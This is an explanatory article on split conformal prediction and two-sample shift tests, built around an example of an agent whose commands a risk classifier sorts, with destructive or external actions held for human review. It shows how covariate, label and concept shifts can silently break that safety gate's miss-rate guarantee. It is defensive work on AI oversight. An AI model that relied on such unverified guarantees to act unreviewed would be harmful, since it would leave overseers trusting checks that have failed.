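# Two-sample and shift-detection tests as evidence that deployment matches calibration

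## What a calibration guarantee assumes and what a two-sample test asks

A two-sample test is a statistical procedure for judging whether two sets of data came from the same distribution, meaning that each kind of case had the same probability in both sources. Machine-learning engineers also call it a shift-detection test because they use it to check whether the cases a system meets in deployment have drifted from those on which they measured its performance.

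A claim such as "the classifier misses the right answer at most one time in twenty" rests on labelled cases collected from particular users in a particular period. Mathematics can guarantee this bound for further cases from the same source, but not for cases from anywhere else. To keep relying on the number after release, a developer therefore needs a reason to think the source has stayed the same. Sometimes the reason given is a two-sample test that found no difference.

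### Split conformal calibration

One widely used guarantee of this kind comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods that output a set of possible answers instead of one. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) presents the most common form, split conformal prediction, as a short recipe that works with any trained model.

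Suppose an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks by issuing commands on a computer, has a second model classify the risk of each command before it runs. The categories might be read-only, state-changing, destructive and external side effect, which are the risk signals listed in *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), a paper on when a small agent should hand a step to a larger model. The second model outputs a set of categories that should contain the correct one, and the agent may act alone only if the set contains neither "destructive" nor "external side effect". The agent's developer has n = 1,000 past actions labelled by human reviewers and will accept a miss rate of up to alpha = 5%, where a miss is a set that leaves out the correct label. The recipe is then as follows.

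1. For each of the n labelled actions, compute a conformal score, a number for how badly the label fits the case according to the model. A common choice is one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct category, so a confident right answer scores near 0 and a confident wrong one near 1.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at rank ceil((n + 1)(1 − alpha)), where "ceil" means rounding up to a whole number. Here 1,001 × 0.95 = 950.95, so the 951st score becomes the threshold.
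3. When a new action arrives, compute the score that each possible category would have, and put into the set every category that scores at or below the threshold.

Suppose the 951st score is 0.90. The set then includes every category to which the model gives a probability of at least 10%. For a command that overwrites a configuration file, the model might give 62% to state-changing, 31% to destructive, 5% to external side effect and 2% to read-only. The set includes the first two, and the agent has to wait for a human.

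The recipe relies on exchangeability, which means that the joint distribution of the cases stays the same when their order changes. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are names pulled from a hat without replacement, even though each draw depends on the earlier ones (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*). If the 1,000 calibration actions and the next action are exchangeable, so are their 1,001 scores, provided the developer chose the model and the score before using the calibration data. Leaving ties aside, the new score is then equally likely to have any rank, so it falls among the lowest 951 of 1,001 with probability 951/1,001, or just over 95%, in which case the set contains the correct label. The same argument gives a miss rate of at most alpha for any n, a theorem that Angelopoulos and Bates credit to Vovk,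 Gammerman and Saunders.

This argument relies on exchangeability and assumes nothing about the quality of the model. Angelopoulos and Bates observe that if the scores were random noise, the sets would still meet the guarantee but would be useless. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) explains that the scores measure how well the model predicts on the calibration sample, and that the exchangeability assumption extends that measurement to future cases.

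The 5% is also an average over all the calibration samples the developer might have drawn. Any one sample gives a threshold that is somewhat too strict or too lax. For independent draws without ties, Angelopoulos and colleagues derive the exact distribution of the true miss rate across samples, which has a standard deviation of about the square root of alpha(1 − alpha)/(n + 2). With 1,000 actions, this is 0.7 percentage points. A developer with an unlucky sample could have a true miss rate of 6% even though nothing has shifted.

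One miss in twenty is too many if the missed category is "destructive" and the agent has access to a company's live systems. A strict variant of the example therefore permits a miss rate of only 1 in 10,000, which requires a much larger calibration set. With fewer than 9,999 labelled actions, the rank in step 2 exceeds n, so no finite threshold exists and the prediction set has to include every category. With exactly 9,999, the threshold is the single highest score, which is unreliable. By the formula for the spread, there is then about a 13.5% chance that the true miss rate is more than double the permitted one. Labelling 99,999 actions would reduce that chance to about 0.5%.

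### The hypothesis under test

The labelled cases come from the calibration distribution, P, and the cases the system receives in use come from the deployment distribution, Q. The guarantee covers deployment if P and Q are the same, or close enough. To check this, the developer in the example collects m = 1,000 further actions, without labels, from a limited release of the agent.

A two-sample test starts from a null hypothesis, here that P = Q, which the tester keeps unless the data count clearly against it. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a simple way to test it, the permutation test. Before looking at the data, the developer chooses a statistic, a number that should grow when the two samples differ, such as the gap between their average command lengths. The developer then pools all 2,000 actions, shuffles them, splits them into two groups of 1,000 and computes the gap again, repeating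 this many times. If P = Q, the real split into old and new actions is equivalent to one more shuffle, so its gap should look like the others.

The p-value measures how unusual the real gap is. It is the share of divisions, counting the real one, in which the gap is at least as large as the real gap. If 29 of 999 shuffles produce a gap that large, the p-value is 30/1,000, or 3%. The developer rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is at most a significance level s fixed in advance, often 5%.

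Such a test can make two kinds of error. A type I error is a false alarm, in which the developer rejects the null hypothesis although P and Q are the same. Its probability is at most s, whatever the data look like. A type II error is a missed difference, in which the test does not reject although P and Q differ. Power is the probability that the test rejects when a stated alternative is true, so it equals one minus the probability of a type II error under that alternative. The developer sets s directly, but power depends on the sample sizes, the statistic and the form of the difference. For example, if the new users delete database tables where the old ones deleted files, and the commands are equally long, a test on command length will reject about as rarely as if nothing had changed.

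Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the conformal set consists of exactly those labels for which a permutation test of the new case against the calibration cases gives a p-value above alpha. The conformal guarantee requires exchangeability to be true, whereas a two-sample test treats it as a null hypothesis and retains it unless there is enough evidence to reject it. An equivalence test instead takes as its null hypothesis that P and Q differ by at least a stated margin, theta, so only a rejection supports the claim that they are close.

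Total variation distance measures how far apart two distributions are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Suppose the developer connected the agent to a payment service after the reviewers had finished labelling, so that a fraction epsilon of the actions in deployment are payments and the rest still follow P. A payment then has probability 0 under P and epsilon under Q. No other event differs by more, so the total variation distance is epsilon. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein-Regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, note that earlier work used this distance to bound how far the miss rate can move.

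They also separate two ways in which P and Q can differ. Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs while the relation between input and label stays fixed. For example, the limited release might attract people who do more database work, but a given database command would still belong in the category the reviewers chose for it. Conditional shift, which Xu and colleagues call concept shift, is a change in the relation itself. If the company stops keeping backups, a command that deletes a folder moves from state-changing to destructive even though its text is the same. The 1,000 actions from the limited release have no labels, so a test on them compares only inputs and cannot detect this kind of change.

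### Where the premise stands in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers of safety-critical machinery routinely write such arguments, which are also called assurance cases. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes them as one proposed way for developers of the most capable AI models to justify a decision to deploy, and notes that some regulatory frameworks already require companies to give their reasons. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how to build safety cases for AI, traces the argument from a top-level goal down through subgoals and strategies to the evidence.

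For the agent, the top claim might be that customers can safely let it work in their accounts. A lower-level claim is that the sorting model misses the right category at most 5% of the time. That claim rests on the conformal calculation and on the premise that the actions in customers' accounts come from the same distribution as the 1,000 labelled ones. The calculation is a theorem, so it is not open to dispute, but the premise is a claim about the world and may be false.

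Safety engineers have noticed that the second support is often weak. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) says that a safety argument has to show that its assumptions are valid and stay valid during operation, but does not discuss this further. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from the research arm of a security company, Kaur (2026) says the minimum requirements for any safety evaluation include "distributional validity", meaning that test inputs represent deployment, as well as adequate statistical power and evidence that good results extend beyond the particular test items.

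Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, go further and estimate the probability that the premise fails. In their example, a component that recognises stop signs on German roads may fail at most 0.2% of the time. Fewer than 149 misses on 100,000 test images with stop signs would establish this with 99.99% confidence, so long as the car stays within the conditions that the images represent. But the car may cross into France, or Germany may redesign its signs. Kläs and colleagues therefore add the probability that the component is working outside its intended scope, and assume the worst case, in which it always fails there. If that probability is 0.05%, testing has to establish a failure rate of at most about 0.15% instead of 0.2%. They think this probability usually cannot be estimated from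 statistics alone, and would combine records of past use with deliberately pessimistic expert judgement.

The same gap can easily arise with AI agents. *CORA* (2026) is a real counterpart of the running example. It is a safety controller for agents that operate mobile phones, and its threshold is set by conformal risk control, which extends conformal prediction from misses to other kinds of loss. The controller met its risk target on held-out test data, but such data usually come from the same collection as the calibration data, so this result is weak evidence about phones in actual use. Agents also act in sequences, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) warns that later steps of a task may follow a different distribution from the steps used for calibration. *Do I Need the Cloud?* avoids this problem by claiming no conformal guarantee, and its system neither checks nor relies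 on exchangeability across steps.

A developer has understandable reasons to fill the gap with a passed two-sample test. Labelling another 1,000 actions means paying reviewers to work out what each command would have done, whereas the test uses unlabelled actions that are already in the logs. It takes little time, needs no judgement from an expert whom a critic could accuse of optimism, and produces a p-value that anyone can compare with a level fixed beforehand. Unlike a written assurance that the calibration data are representative, the test could also have failed.

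A sample from Q exists only once the system is in some kind of use, so a test made before release has to compare the calibration data with a stand-in, such as a trial or the records of an earlier system. The limited release in the example is also a stand-in. Its users may be employees or volunteers who like trying new software. A pass supports the claim that their actions resemble the calibration data, but the test has no data on whether the general public will use the agent the same way. People may well hand over longer and riskier tasks as they come to trust the agent, in which case the release itself changes Q. Testing actions from general use avoids the need for a stand-in, but by the time the developer has collected m of them, the agent has already carried out many of those actions on the basis of the guarantee in question.

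## What has to match for the guarantee to carry over

Even with a good sample from Q, the developer has to decide what the sample should have in common with the calibration data. "Deployment matches calibration" can mean at least four things, listed here from strongest to weakest.

1. P and Q are the same. Every event has the same probability in calibration and in deployment.
2. P and Q are close. No event differs in probability by more than some small amount.
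3. The conformal scores have close distributions, whatever else about the cases has changed.
4. The correct label scores above the threshold about as often in deployment as in calibration.

Each claim implies the next. Identical distributions are also close. The score depends only on the case and its label, so if no event involving cases and labels has changed much in probability, no event involving scores has either. One such event is the correct label scoring above the threshold. Only this event affects the miss rate, because the prediction set leaves out the correct label exactly when it occurs. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) defines the miss rate under shift as the probability of this event.

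These implications do not hold in reverse. For example, the model gave the command that overwrites a configuration file 62% for state-changing and 31% for destructive, so these labels score 0.38 and 0.69. If the company stops keeping backups, the correct label for such commands changes from state-changing to destructive, and its score rises from 0.38 to 0.69. P and Q then differ, and so do the score distributions. But both scores are below the threshold of 0.90, so the set still contains the correct label and the miss rate stays the same.

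### How far the miss rate can move

In what follows, P and Q describe cases together with their correct labels. Write A for the event that the correct label scores above the threshold, and treat the threshold as fixed for the moment. The miss rate is then P(A) for cases from the calibration distribution and Q(A) in deployment. Since A is a single event, its probability cannot differ by more than the total variation distance, TV(P, Q):

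|Q(A) − P(A)| ≤ TV(P, Q)

Whether A happens depends only on the score, so the same argument works for the distributions of the scores alone. Every event about scores is also an event about cases and labels, which means that the distance between the score distributions is never the larger of the two:

|Q(A) − P(A)| ≤ TV(scores) ≤ TV(P, Q)

In practice, the threshold varies with the calibration sample, but the inequalities hold for every threshold the sample could produce. If the new case is independent of the calibration data, they also hold on average over samples. The conformal guarantee keeps the average of P(A) at or below alpha, so the average miss rate in deployment is at most alpha plus either distance.

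The payment service from the earlier example comes close to this limit. Suppose 2% of deployed actions are payments, which the calibration data did not contain. The sorting model mistakes every payment for an ordinary web request and gives "external side effect" a probability below 10%, so the set always leaves out the correct label. The other 98% of actions still have a miss rate of 5%. The overall miss rate is 0.98 × 5% + 2% = 6.9%, against a limit of 5% + 2% = 7%. In 10,000 actions, that is 690 misses, 200 of them payments, instead of 500. More generally, if the set leaves out the correct label for a fraction r of the new cases, the miss rate is (1 − epsilon) × alpha + epsilon × r. If r were 5%, the payments would not change the overall miss rate.

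A shift of the same size does much less harm when it removes cases. Suppose instead that 2% of the calibration actions were payments, and that deployment has no payments but is otherwise the same. The total variation distance is again 2%. With a 5% miss rate in calibration, the miss rate in deployment is at most 5%/0.98, or about 5.1%, which it reaches if none of the calibration misses were payments.

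Where the scores have changed also matters. Xu and colleagues object that total variation distance ignores this, although the miss rate depends on a single point, the threshold. If two score distributions differed only below 0.5, the total variation distance could be large and a threshold of 0.90 would still perform exactly as before. The Kolmogorov distance gives a tighter limit. It is the largest difference, at any threshold, between the two distributions' shares of scores at or below that threshold. It considers only events of the form "the score is at most this value", so it never exceeds the total variation distance between the scores.

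The derivation above assumes that all the calibration cases come independently from one distribution. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) proves a related result without that assumption. For each of the n calibration cases, it considers the total variation distance between the joint distribution of all n + 1 scores before and after swapping that case with the new one. These distances are all zero if the cases are exchangeable. In general, the miss rate exceeds alpha by at most the sum of the n distances, divided by n + 1. For independent cases, each distance is at most twice the distance between the distributions of that calibration case and the new one, because the swap changes the distribution at two positions.

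In the payment example, this gives a limit of about 9%, which is looser than the 7% from the direct argument. But the result also applies when the calibration cases differ among themselves, as they may well do if the developer collected the 1,000 actions over a year in which the agent's users changed.

Barber and colleagues also measured how drift affects ordinary conformal prediction on real data. On Australian electricity records from 1996 to 1999, prediction intervals that should have contained the true value 90% of the time did so 85.2% of the time. When they shuffled the records, which makes them exchangeable, coverage was 89.9%. In a second experiment, they used American counties in the Eastern time zone to predict how Democratic votes had changed between 2016 and 2020 in the other counties. Coverage fell to 74.3%, again against a target of 90%.

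An additive limit is of little use when the permitted miss rate is very small, as Barber and colleagues acknowledge. They offer a multiplicative limit under stronger assumptions. In the strict variant of the running example, where alpha is 1 in 10,000, a new kind of action that makes up only 0.1% of deployment can raise the miss rate to about 11 in 10,000. To use the additive limit to rule out more than a doubling of the rate, the developer would have to know that the total variation distance is at most 1 in 10,000. The developer cannot establish any useful upper limit on that distance from samples without assuming something about the form of P and Q.

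### Why matching inputs are not sufficient

All these inequalities involve the correct labels, which the 1,000 actions from the limited release do not have. Comparing the inputs alone is not enough, because the labels can differ in distribution even when the inputs match.

Suppose the company rewrites its risk policy for accounts that hold customer records. These accounts produce a random tenth of all actions, and nothing in the text of a command shows which account it runs in. The new policy changes the correct label of each of these actions to one outside its prediction set. The other nine tenths still have a miss rate of 5%, so the overall miss rate is 0.9 × 5% + 10% = 14.5%, almost three times the permitted rate.

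The commands have the same distribution as before, so the null hypothesis of a two-sample test on them is true. The test rejects with probability at most s, however many actions the developer collects. Testing learned features, the model's probabilities or the prediction sets instead of the raw text does not help, because all of them are computed from the text. The scores of the correct labels would show the change clearly, but computing them requires the correct labels.

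Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this point in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. A developer who knows the exact calibration distribution of inputs and labels, and the exact deployment distribution of inputs, has more information than any finite sample could provide. Even so, the developer can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in deployment only if their assumptions about the shift leave just one possible relation between input and label.

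The proof is by counterexample. Suppose the assumptions allow two possible relations between the input and a label that is either 0 or 1. Consider a classifier that predicts 0 wherever a 1 is more probable under the first relation than under the second, and predicts 1 wherever a 1 is less probable under the first. This classifier makes more errors under the first relation than under the second. But the developer has the same information in both cases, so no calculation from it can give the right error rate for both. The same argument applies to conformal prediction whenever two possible relations differ in how often the correct label falls outside the prediction sets.

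Covariate shift and label shift are both ordinary assumptions, but they can fit the same unlabelled data perfectly while implying different error rates for the same classifier. Garg and colleagues consider two classes whose inputs follow overlapping bell curves, and a deployment in which more inputs come from one curve and fewer from the other. Under covariate shift, the probability that an input in the overlap belongs to a given class stays the same. Under label shift, the proportions of the classes change while the inputs typical of each class stay the same, so that probability changes.

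Despite this result, unlabelled data can still be useful in practice. Garg and colleagues propose a method for estimating accuracy from them. It finds the confidence threshold at which the share of labelled cases below it equals the model's known error rate, then uses the share of deployment inputs below that threshold as the estimate of the new error rate. Across a range of image and text benchmarks, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But many of the shifts in those benchmarks, such as image corruptions, do not change what the labels mean. A blurred picture of a dog, for example, is still a picture of a dog. After the change of risk policy, the share of low-confidence commands would be the same as before, so the method would give the old error rate. Garg and colleagues say that their method, like every method of this kind, must fail on some shifts.

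Later work also obtains guarantees from unlabelled deployment data by assuming more about the shift. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, assume that deployment contains the same subpopulations as calibration in different proportions. One of their methods trains a classifier to recognise the subpopulations, estimates the new proportions from unlabelled inputs, and reweights the calibration scores to match. They prove that the miss rate stays at or below alpha if the classifier's estimates are right on average for every mixture that might occur. This is consistent with the impossibility result because the method assumes that the relation between input and label stays the same within each subpopulation, an assumption the new risk policy would violate.

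### Shifts that do no harm

The guarantee can carry over even when the inputs don't match. Suppose an update to the agent's software puts a session number in front of every command, and the sorting model's scores don't depend on that number. Every deployed action then begins with a session number and no calibration action does, so the total variation distance between P and Q is 1, the largest possible value. A test that compares the beginnings of commands would reject the null hypothesis after a handful of actions. But the scores and the miss rate would stay the same.

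Barber and colleagues make the same observation about drift in features that a model does not use for prediction. They add a mathematical example in which the inputs to a linear regression depend on one another over time, while the relation between input and label stays fixed. Swapping two cases affects the distribution of the data even as the sample grows, but its effect on the distribution of the prediction errors shrinks toward zero, provided the number of features is small enough relative to the sample.

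A shift can also be harmless because its effects cancel. Suppose the calibration actions were split equally among file, network and database commands, with miss rates of 2%, 5% and 8%, for an average of 5%. If the agent's users in deployment issue no network commands and split their actions equally between files and databases, the average is still 5%. If they issue no file commands and split their actions equally between the network and databases, the average rises to 6.5%, which breaks the guarantee. The total variation distance is one third in both cases, and a test on the inputs that rejected P = Q would be correct in both.

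Wang and colleagues illustrate this with mixtures of four subpopulations. One new mixture leaves coverage roughly where it should be, a second causes too many misses, and a third causes too few. Too few misses means the sets contain more categories than they need to, so the agent in the example would stop more often to wait for a human.

If correct labels arrive continually, a developer does not need to compare distributions. Gibbs and Candès's method makes the prediction sets larger after each miss and slightly smaller after each success. They prove that the long-run miss rate reaches its target however the data are generated. With a starting level of 5% and the step size from their experiments, the average miss rate over 10,000 actions is guaranteed to be within two percentage points of the target. However, using this method for the agent would require reviewers to label every action soon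 after it happens.

### Testing whether the labels still follow the inputs

If the inputs have changed but the relation of label to input has not (covariate shift), the developer may be able to keep using the old labels. Gibbs and Candès describe an earlier method for doing this, which weights each calibration case by the ratio of its input's probability under Q to that under P. The method works only for covariate shift and needs an accurate estimate of the ratio. Hu and Lei (2020), in *A Distribution-Free Test of Covariate Shift Using Conformal Prediction*, devised a test of whether a shift is of this kind. The null hypothesis is that the distribution of labels for any given input is the same in both sources, though the distribution of inputs may differ.

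The test requires labelled cases from both calibration and deployment, although the deployment sample can be much smaller. Applying it to the agent takes four steps.

1. Set aside part of each sample and use it to train two classifiers that tell calibration actions from deployment actions. One receives only the command, and the other receives the command with its label.
2. From the first classifier, estimate how much more common each command is in deployment than in calibration. Combine the two classifiers to estimate how much more common each label is, for a given command, in calibration than in deployment.
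3. Match each of K remaining deployment actions with its own batch of, say, ten unused calibration actions. Rank the deployment action within the batch by the label ratio, using the command ratio as a weight so that differences in the inputs do not count. Express the rank as a number between 0 and 1.
4. Average the K ranks. If the labels still follow the inputs in the same way, each rank is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the relation has changed, deployment actions tend to rank low.

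The test statistic is √(12K) × (1/2 − average rank). Under the null hypothesis it has approximately a standard normal distribution, so at s = 5% the developer rejects if it exceeds about 1.64. With 1,000 labelled actions from each source and batches of ten, the paper's advice gives K = 50, and the test rejects if the average rank is below about 0.43.

Hu and Lei prove that the test's power against any change in the relation approaches 1 as the samples grow, provided the estimates of both ratios become accurate. With enough labels, it would therefore detect the rewritten risk policy, which no test on the commands alone could do. The false-alarm rate also depends on how accurate the estimates are. In simulations at a 5% significance level, logistic regression classifiers kept false alarms near that rate, but random forest classifiers failed to in every setting tested, so a rejection may come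 from a badly chosen classifier rather than a change in the labels. *Conditional Testing based on Localized Conformal p-values* (2024) extends the approach, and its second sample is also labelled.

The test also assumes that any input that can occur in one source can occur in the other. It can't cover payments, which never occurred in calibration, because there is no earlier relation between input and label to compare them with. It also checks for any change in that relation, including harmless ones such as the new label for commands that overwrite a configuration file. A developer who wants to reuse old labels by reweighting them has good reason to run it. If a developer only wants to know the miss rate, they could use the same labelled deployment actions to count how often the prediction sets omit the correct label.

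## How the tests work, from single features to learned representations

The shifts a two-sample test can detect depend on its statistic and on the data the developer computes it from. Those data may be the raw inputs or numbers that a trained network derives from them.

### The permutation principle

The permutation test described earlier works with any statistic because, if P = Q, every way of dividing the pooled cases into an "old" and a "new" group was equally likely. Suppose the developer has three old commands that are 10, 12 and 15 characters long, and three new ones that are 31, 36 and 40 characters long. There are 20 ways to divide six commands into two labelled groups of three. The real division and its reverse, in which the short commands count as new, give the largest gap between the average lengths. The p-value is 2/20, or 10%, so samples this small can never lead to a rejection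 at s = 5%. With four commands in each group there are 70 divisions, and the smallest possible p-value is 2/70, or about 2.9%.

If a developer tries twenty statistics and reports the one with the largest gap, the result is valid only if the developer repeats the whole search in every shuffle, or searches on one part of the data and tests on the rest. Shuffling individual actions can also cause false alarms, because actions from one session resemble each other. If the 1,000 new actions come from only 40 sessions, they may look unlike a random thousand even though nothing has changed. Shuffling whole sessions avoids this problem but leaves far fewer units to compare.

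### Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on single features

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares one numerical feature at a time, such as the length of a command.

1. For each value z, compute the share of calibration cases in which the feature is at most z, and the same share for the deployment cases.
2. Find the z at which the two shares differ most. The size of that difference, D, is the statistic.
3. Reject P = Q if D exceeds a threshold. For a continuous feature, the distribution of D under the null hypothesis is known, so the developer can look up the threshold without shuffling. With n = m = 1,000 and s = 5%, it is about 0.061.

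If 70% of the old commands but only 62% of the new ones have at most 40 characters, D is at least 0.08 and the test rejects. D estimates the Kolmogorov distance, which the previous section applied to the scores of correct labels. Here the feature can be anything the developer can compute without labels.

Most inputs have many features, and testing each at 5% would produce too many false alarms. With ten independent features, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level s by the number of features K and rejects P = Q if any feature has a p-value below s/K. This keeps the overall false-alarm rate at or below s however the features depend on one another. But it also raises the threshold for each feature, in the example from 0.061 to about 0.077 for ten features and to about 0.102 for 784, the number of pixels in a small greyscale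 image.

Testing features one by one misses changes in how they combine. Suppose the old users read files by day and deleted them by night, and the new users do the reverse. If the totals for each time of day and each type of command stay the same, a test on either feature alone has no change to detect. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) reports this failure on artificial data streams in which the relation between the inputs and the label changed but the distribution of the inputs did not. Each test received both the inputs and the labels. KS tests on individual columns missed every change in two of the five families of streams, while tests that compare whole cases detected the changes in all five.

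### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole cases by means of a kernel, a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two cases are. If P and Q are the same, a calibration case should be as similar, on average, to a deployment case as to another calibration case. The squared MMD is

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where E means the average over random draws, x and x′ are two independent cases from P, and y and y′ are two from Q. To estimate it, the developer averages the kernel over all pairs of old actions, all pairs of new actions and all mixed pairs. If these averages are 0.42, 0.48 and 0.43, the estimate is 0.42 + 0.48 − 0.86 = 0.04. A permutation test then gives the p-value. It can reuse the similarities already computed, since a shuffle changes only which pairs count as mixed.

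For numerical data, a common kernel is k(x, y) = exp(−d²/b), where d is the distance between the two cases and b sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. In *Testing Hypotheses by Regularized Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, Danafar, Rancoita and colleagues (2013) state the main theorem about MMD, that for a large class of kernels it is zero only if P = Q. With enough data, such a test detects any difference, but with a limited sample, the choice of b matters a lot. If b is very small, every case resembles only itself and the averages contain almost no information, while if b is very large, all cases look alike and only coarse differences remain visible. Danafar and colleagues tested their methods on a uniform distribution and a copy of it with a ripple added. Faster ripples are harder to detect because a kernel that averages over wide stretches smooths them away.

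A common default sets b from the median distance between cases in the pooled sample. The computation becomes slow for large samples, since even 2,000 actions form about two million pairs. Pullu and colleagues, who work with tables of 137.5 million rows, use an approximation called random Fourier features. It converts each case into a few hundred random wave-like features and compares the average features of the two samples, so computing time grows in proportion to the number of cases rather than to its square.

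### Classifiers and deep kernels

A classifier two-sample test turns the problem into a prediction task.

1. Split both samples in half.
2. Train a classifier on the first halves to tell old actions from new ones.
3. Measure its accuracy on the second halves. If P = Q, the source of an action is unpredictable, so each answer is right with probability one half.
4. Reject P = Q if the accuracy is too high for guessing.

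With 500 old and 500 new actions held out, the test rejects at s = 5% if the classifier labels at least 527 of them correctly. The developer can get this threshold from the binomial distribution or by shuffling the labels "old" and "new" among the held-out actions.

The accuracy also measures a difference between P and Q. Let B be the event that the classifier calls an action new. With equal numbers from each source, the expected accuracy is 1/2 + (Q(B) − P(B))/2, so an accuracy of 54% means that Q and P differ by about 8 percentage points in the probability they give to B. The total variation distance is at least this large, although sampling error affects the estimate. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) uses held-out accuracy in a similar way to estimate how far the conditions in two road tests differ. The distance can be much larger than the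 accuracy suggests, because a badly trained classifier can score near 50% even when the samples are easy to tell apart.

A deep kernel combines MMD with a trained neural network, measuring the distance between the network's outputs for two inputs rather than between the raw inputs. The developer trains the network on half of each sample to maximise the estimated MMD² divided by its standard deviation. In large samples, a higher ratio means a higher probability of rejection. The developer then freezes the network and runs an ordinary MMD permutation test on the other halves. Training can make the kernel sensitive to a small region where the samples differ, which a kernel with one fixed width might smooth over. But training uses half of the data, and the network may fail to detect the difference.

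### Learned features and the changed null hypothesis

Developers often run these tests on features from a network trained for another purpose, because raw inputs can be a poor guide to similarity. Two commands can share almost all their characters but do completely different things, and two photographs of the same dog can differ in every pixel. A network trained on a relevant task represents such inputs with more meaningful numbers, and usually far fewer of them. For the agent, the developer could use the sorting model's four risk-category probabilities or the few hundred numbers in the preceding layer.

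This choice changes the null hypothesis from P = Q to the hypothesis that f(x), the list of features computed from input x, has the same distribution in both sources. If P = Q, the feature distributions are also equal, so the false-alarm rate is still at most s, as long as the network was not trained on the calibration cases used in the test. Networks often give more confident outputs on cases they were trained on.

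Matching feature distributions do not imply matching input distributions, because different inputs can have the same features. In the payment example, the sorting model mistakes payments for ordinary web requests. If it gives both the same probabilities, payments could replace some of the web requests without changing the distribution of the model's outputs. The null hypothesis of a test on those outputs would then be true, and the test would reject no more often than s, even though the prediction set would leave out the correct label for every payment. Features from an earlier layer might separate payments from web requests, but a test on them could also reject because of differences that don't affect the miss rate.

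Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, acknowledge that shifts that disappear in the features are trivial to construct, but speculate that they are very rare unless someone causes them deliberately. This may be true of noisy or rotated images, which were among the shifts they studied. Their speculation is less reassuring for new kinds of input, since a network has had no reason to learn to distinguish something absent from its training data.

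### The Failing Loudly study

Rabanser and colleagues ran the first broad comparison of these methods for machine learning, and later work still uses it as a benchmark. They used two collections of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs in ten classes). They left one sample unchanged and altered the other by adding noise, by rotating, moving or enlarging the images, by removing images of one class, or by making small adversarial changes designed to mislead a classifier. They applied most shifts at three intensities and to 10%, 50% or 100% of the images. They ran the tests on between 10 and 10,000 altered images, with a limit of 1,000 for MMD because it takes more computation, and used a significance level of 5%.

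The researchers combined each test with several ways of reducing an image to fewer numbers. The table lists some of these combinations and the share of simulated shifts each one detected, averaged over both collections.

| Test and data | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS on raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| KS on a classifier's probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on raw pixels | 28% | 55% | not run |
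| MMD on features from an untrained network | 43% | 61% | not run |
| MMD on a classifier's probabilities | 35% | 50% | not run |
| Classifier trained to tell the samples apart | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The best combination overall was KS tests on the probabilities from a classifier trained to recognise the ten classes. The idea came from earlier work by Lipton, Wang and Smola on shifts that change only how common each class is. Under such a shift, the proportions of predicted classes equal the true proportions multiplied by the classifier's confusion matrix, which records how often it mistakes one class for another. If that matrix is invertible, any change in the true proportions also changes the predicted ones, so a test can look for the shift in the predictions alone. Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that the method also worked well for other kinds of shift, to which this argument doesn't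 apply.

The design of the experiment probably explains part of this success. The Bonferroni correction is mild for ten probabilities but much stricter for raw images, which have 784 or 3,072 values. Many of the simulated shifts also damaged the images in ways that disturb a classifier's predictions. But with MMD, the probabilities gave the lowest detection rate of all the reductions at 1,000 images, so they are not inherently better.

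The averages combine very different results for different shifts. With 20 images, the best combination always detected a shift in which every image came from one class and some were also moved or rotated. With 1,000 images, it detected the removal of images from one class 40% of the time. Even with 10,000 images, it detected faint noise in only 10% of trials. Detection also depended on the share of images affected. With 1,000 images, the detection rate was 84% for shifts that affected every image and 54% for those that affected a tenth of them.

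Rabanser and colleagues also found real shifts that did no harm. Most users of MNIST had assumed that its official split into training and test images was random. The tests rejected this assumption, and closer inspection showed that the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. In another dataset, they split photographs of objects by viewing angle. The tests detected the split, but it did not reduce the classifier's accuracy.

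To tell harmful shifts from harmless ones, Rabanser and colleagues suggest training a classifier to separate the two samples, labelling the cases it most confidently classifies as new, and checking the original model on them. They report that this check usually gave a good approximation of the model's accuracy under the shift. For the agent, reviewers would label perhaps 30 commands instead of 1,000. Because the method selects the most unusual commands, their error rate could not replace the overall miss rate.

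### Comparisons from 2026

Pullu and colleagues repeated part of the study with their own software, and their detection rates for three methods differed from the originals by 3 to 5 percentage points on average. They ran the tests on pixels or random combinations of pixels, not on learned features. On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 images, KS tests never detected the adversarial changes and MMD detected 7% of them. In the original study, KS tests on a classifier's probabilities detected 83%, averaged over both image collections. The choice of features mattered far more than the choice of test here, because adversarial changes are designed to alter the classifier's output but barely alter the distribution of each pixel.

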